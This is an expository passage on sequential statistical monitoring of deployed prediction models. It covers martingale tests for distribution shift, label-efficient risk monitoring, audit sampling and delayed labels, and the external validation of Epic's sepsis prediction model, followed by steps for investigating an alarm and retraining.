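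An experiment on medical expenditure data introduced a covariate shift that didn't reduce the coverage of the model's prediction intervals. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted martingale adapted without raising one. The experiment then changed the relationship between inputs and labels and compared detection delays at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Tracking the error, after Podkopaev and Ramdas |
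|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 cases | 115 cases | 537 cases |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights made almost no difference to the delay, so their benefit is in avoiding unnecessary alarms. Tracking the error took longer, but its alarms are evidence that the error has risen, while a martingale alarm is evidence only that the data no longer fit the assumption.

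Comparing the two martingales can suggest the cause of an alarm. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept shift, and if both do, they diagnose a covariate shift too extreme to adapt to. This diagnosis is uncertain because the input martingale may have missed a covariate shift, and both kinds of shift can happen together.

Prinster and colleagues later corrected their general theorem, which had omitted the assumption that the distribution of a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

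### Monitoring with few labels

Labels are often expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with guesses from a second model. Suppose these guesses imply that the deployed model has a 6% error rate on unlabelled patients. On the labelled patients, the guesses imply 7% but the true error rate is 10%, so the estimate for unlabelled patients is raised by 3 points to 9%. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor.

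The tests used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. In an image experiment with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for labelled cases alone. A method that used only unlabelled cases raised no alarm. In another experiment, a language model started to receive harder questions at step 200, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for labelled cases alone.

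The unlabelled cases therefore saved 30 to 40 steps out of delays of 200 or more. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a hospital that wanted a limit of 1% would have to wait longer.

### Which cases to label, and when

The hospital may learn the outcome only for patients it follows up. It then has no labels for the patients whom the classifier wrongly sent home, so the monitor can't detect a rise in missed patients. The analysts can avoid this by choosing an audit sample at random, regardless of the classifier's answer, and asking clinicians to establish the correct label for everyone in it. They could also sample doubtful cases more often and correct for this with weights. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies betting to audits of this kind.

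Auditing fewer patients delays the alarm. If the hospital audits one patient in ten, it gets 2.7 labels a day, so the 223 cases in the earlier example take 83 days to collect. If each label takes 30 days to arrive, the alarm comes about 113 days after the error rate rises to 10%. By then the classifier has processed about 3,050 patients and misclassified about 305 of them. Auditing every patient would shorten the delay to about 38 days.

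Late labels can also bias the monitor. If patients who were wrongly sent home come back within days, while correct decisions take a month to confirm, mistakes will be overrepresented among the first labels to arrive. The analysts can prevent this by waiting until all the audited patients admitted in a given week have labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that sequential methods could help organisations judge whether their evidence about a model is still sufficient while labels are pending, but finds that nobody has yet used them for this.

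### A sepsis model in hospitals

In 2018, the medical software company Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent results from 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites an earlier study of admitted patients in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

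Labelled monitoring could have quickly revealed a failure this large. Suppose a hospital had relied on the model to detect at least 60% of sepsis cases, but it detected only 33%. Someone betting on 33% would expect to reach a wealth of 100 after about 31 sepsis patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The score cutoff needed to detect 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a cutoff chosen at one hospital could perform very differently at another. At those cutoffs, 13% to 26% of flagged patients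 had sepsis.

The 60% figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis before a usable score was available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises against using first-hour scores without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If the hospital counts them as missed, the model detects about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The result also depends on whether analysts count hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version when each hospital stay is counted once, but 0.62 when every prediction is counted. By the second count, there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

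### When decisions change the data

The sepsis study also shows how a model can affect the labels used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organ function had worsened. An alert may prompt a clinician to place those orders, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated don't appear as missed cases. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level after the new model arrived, which is some evidence against a large effect. But the original model had already been sending alerts, so we can't tell from this comparison how alerts in general affect the labels.

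Feedback can also make a good model look bad. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients flagged by the hospital's classifier would deteriorate without a visit, and the visits prevent half of these cases. Only 10 of the 100 flags then appear correct in the records. If the analysts retrain on these records, the new classifier will underestimate such patients' risk and flag fewer of them.

The most direct remedy is to run the model silently for a while, recording its predictions without showing them to clinicians. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Clinicians could instead judge a random sample of patients on what was known at the time of the prediction, though this replaces an observed outcome with an opinion.

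Feedback can also change the inputs. If follow-up visits improve patients' health, their readings at the next admission will differ from the old ones, and an exchangeability monitor may raise an alarm even though the classifier works as well as before. The labelled bet on the error rate remains valid as long as the labels are correct.

### What to do after an alarm

The analysts should first rule out a recording fault by checking the software logs and looking for measurements that changed suddenly. They can then compare error rates between patient groups and ask clinicians whether any guidance has changed. Meanwhile, the hospital can stop using the classifier for the affected patients, or for everyone if the cause is unknown, and have clinicians decide instead.

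They also need fresh labels, because a wealth of 100 doesn't measure the error rate. The cases that triggered the alarm will tend to overstate the rate, since alarms usually follow a run of mistakes. If the current rate is near 10%, they can estimate it to within about 2.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence, from a new random sample of 500 patients.

If the rate is too high, the hospital has to retrain the classifier on data that still apply. Vovk and colleagues suggest running an exchangeability test backwards from the most recent records and keeping the records tested before it detects a change. If the labelling rule has changed, the analysts may also be able to correct the old labels, for example by applying the new guidance to past patients.

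To make unnecessary retraining less likely, Vovk and colleagues split the training data into three parts and run three martingales, each based on a model trained on two of the parts. They retrain when two of the three reach 100. If nothing changes, the expected number of martingales that ever reach 100 is at most 0.03. Retraining requires two, so the probability of retraining unnecessarily is at most half that, or 1.5%.

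The retrained classifier needs its own held-out test and a new monitor that starts with a wealth of 1. If each monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm, ten monitors run in succession can have up to a 10% chance of at least one. The hospital can keep the total below 1% by setting the threshold at 200 for the first monitor and doubling it at each restart. In the example with error rates of 5% and 10%, each doubling adds about 34 labelled cases to the delay.
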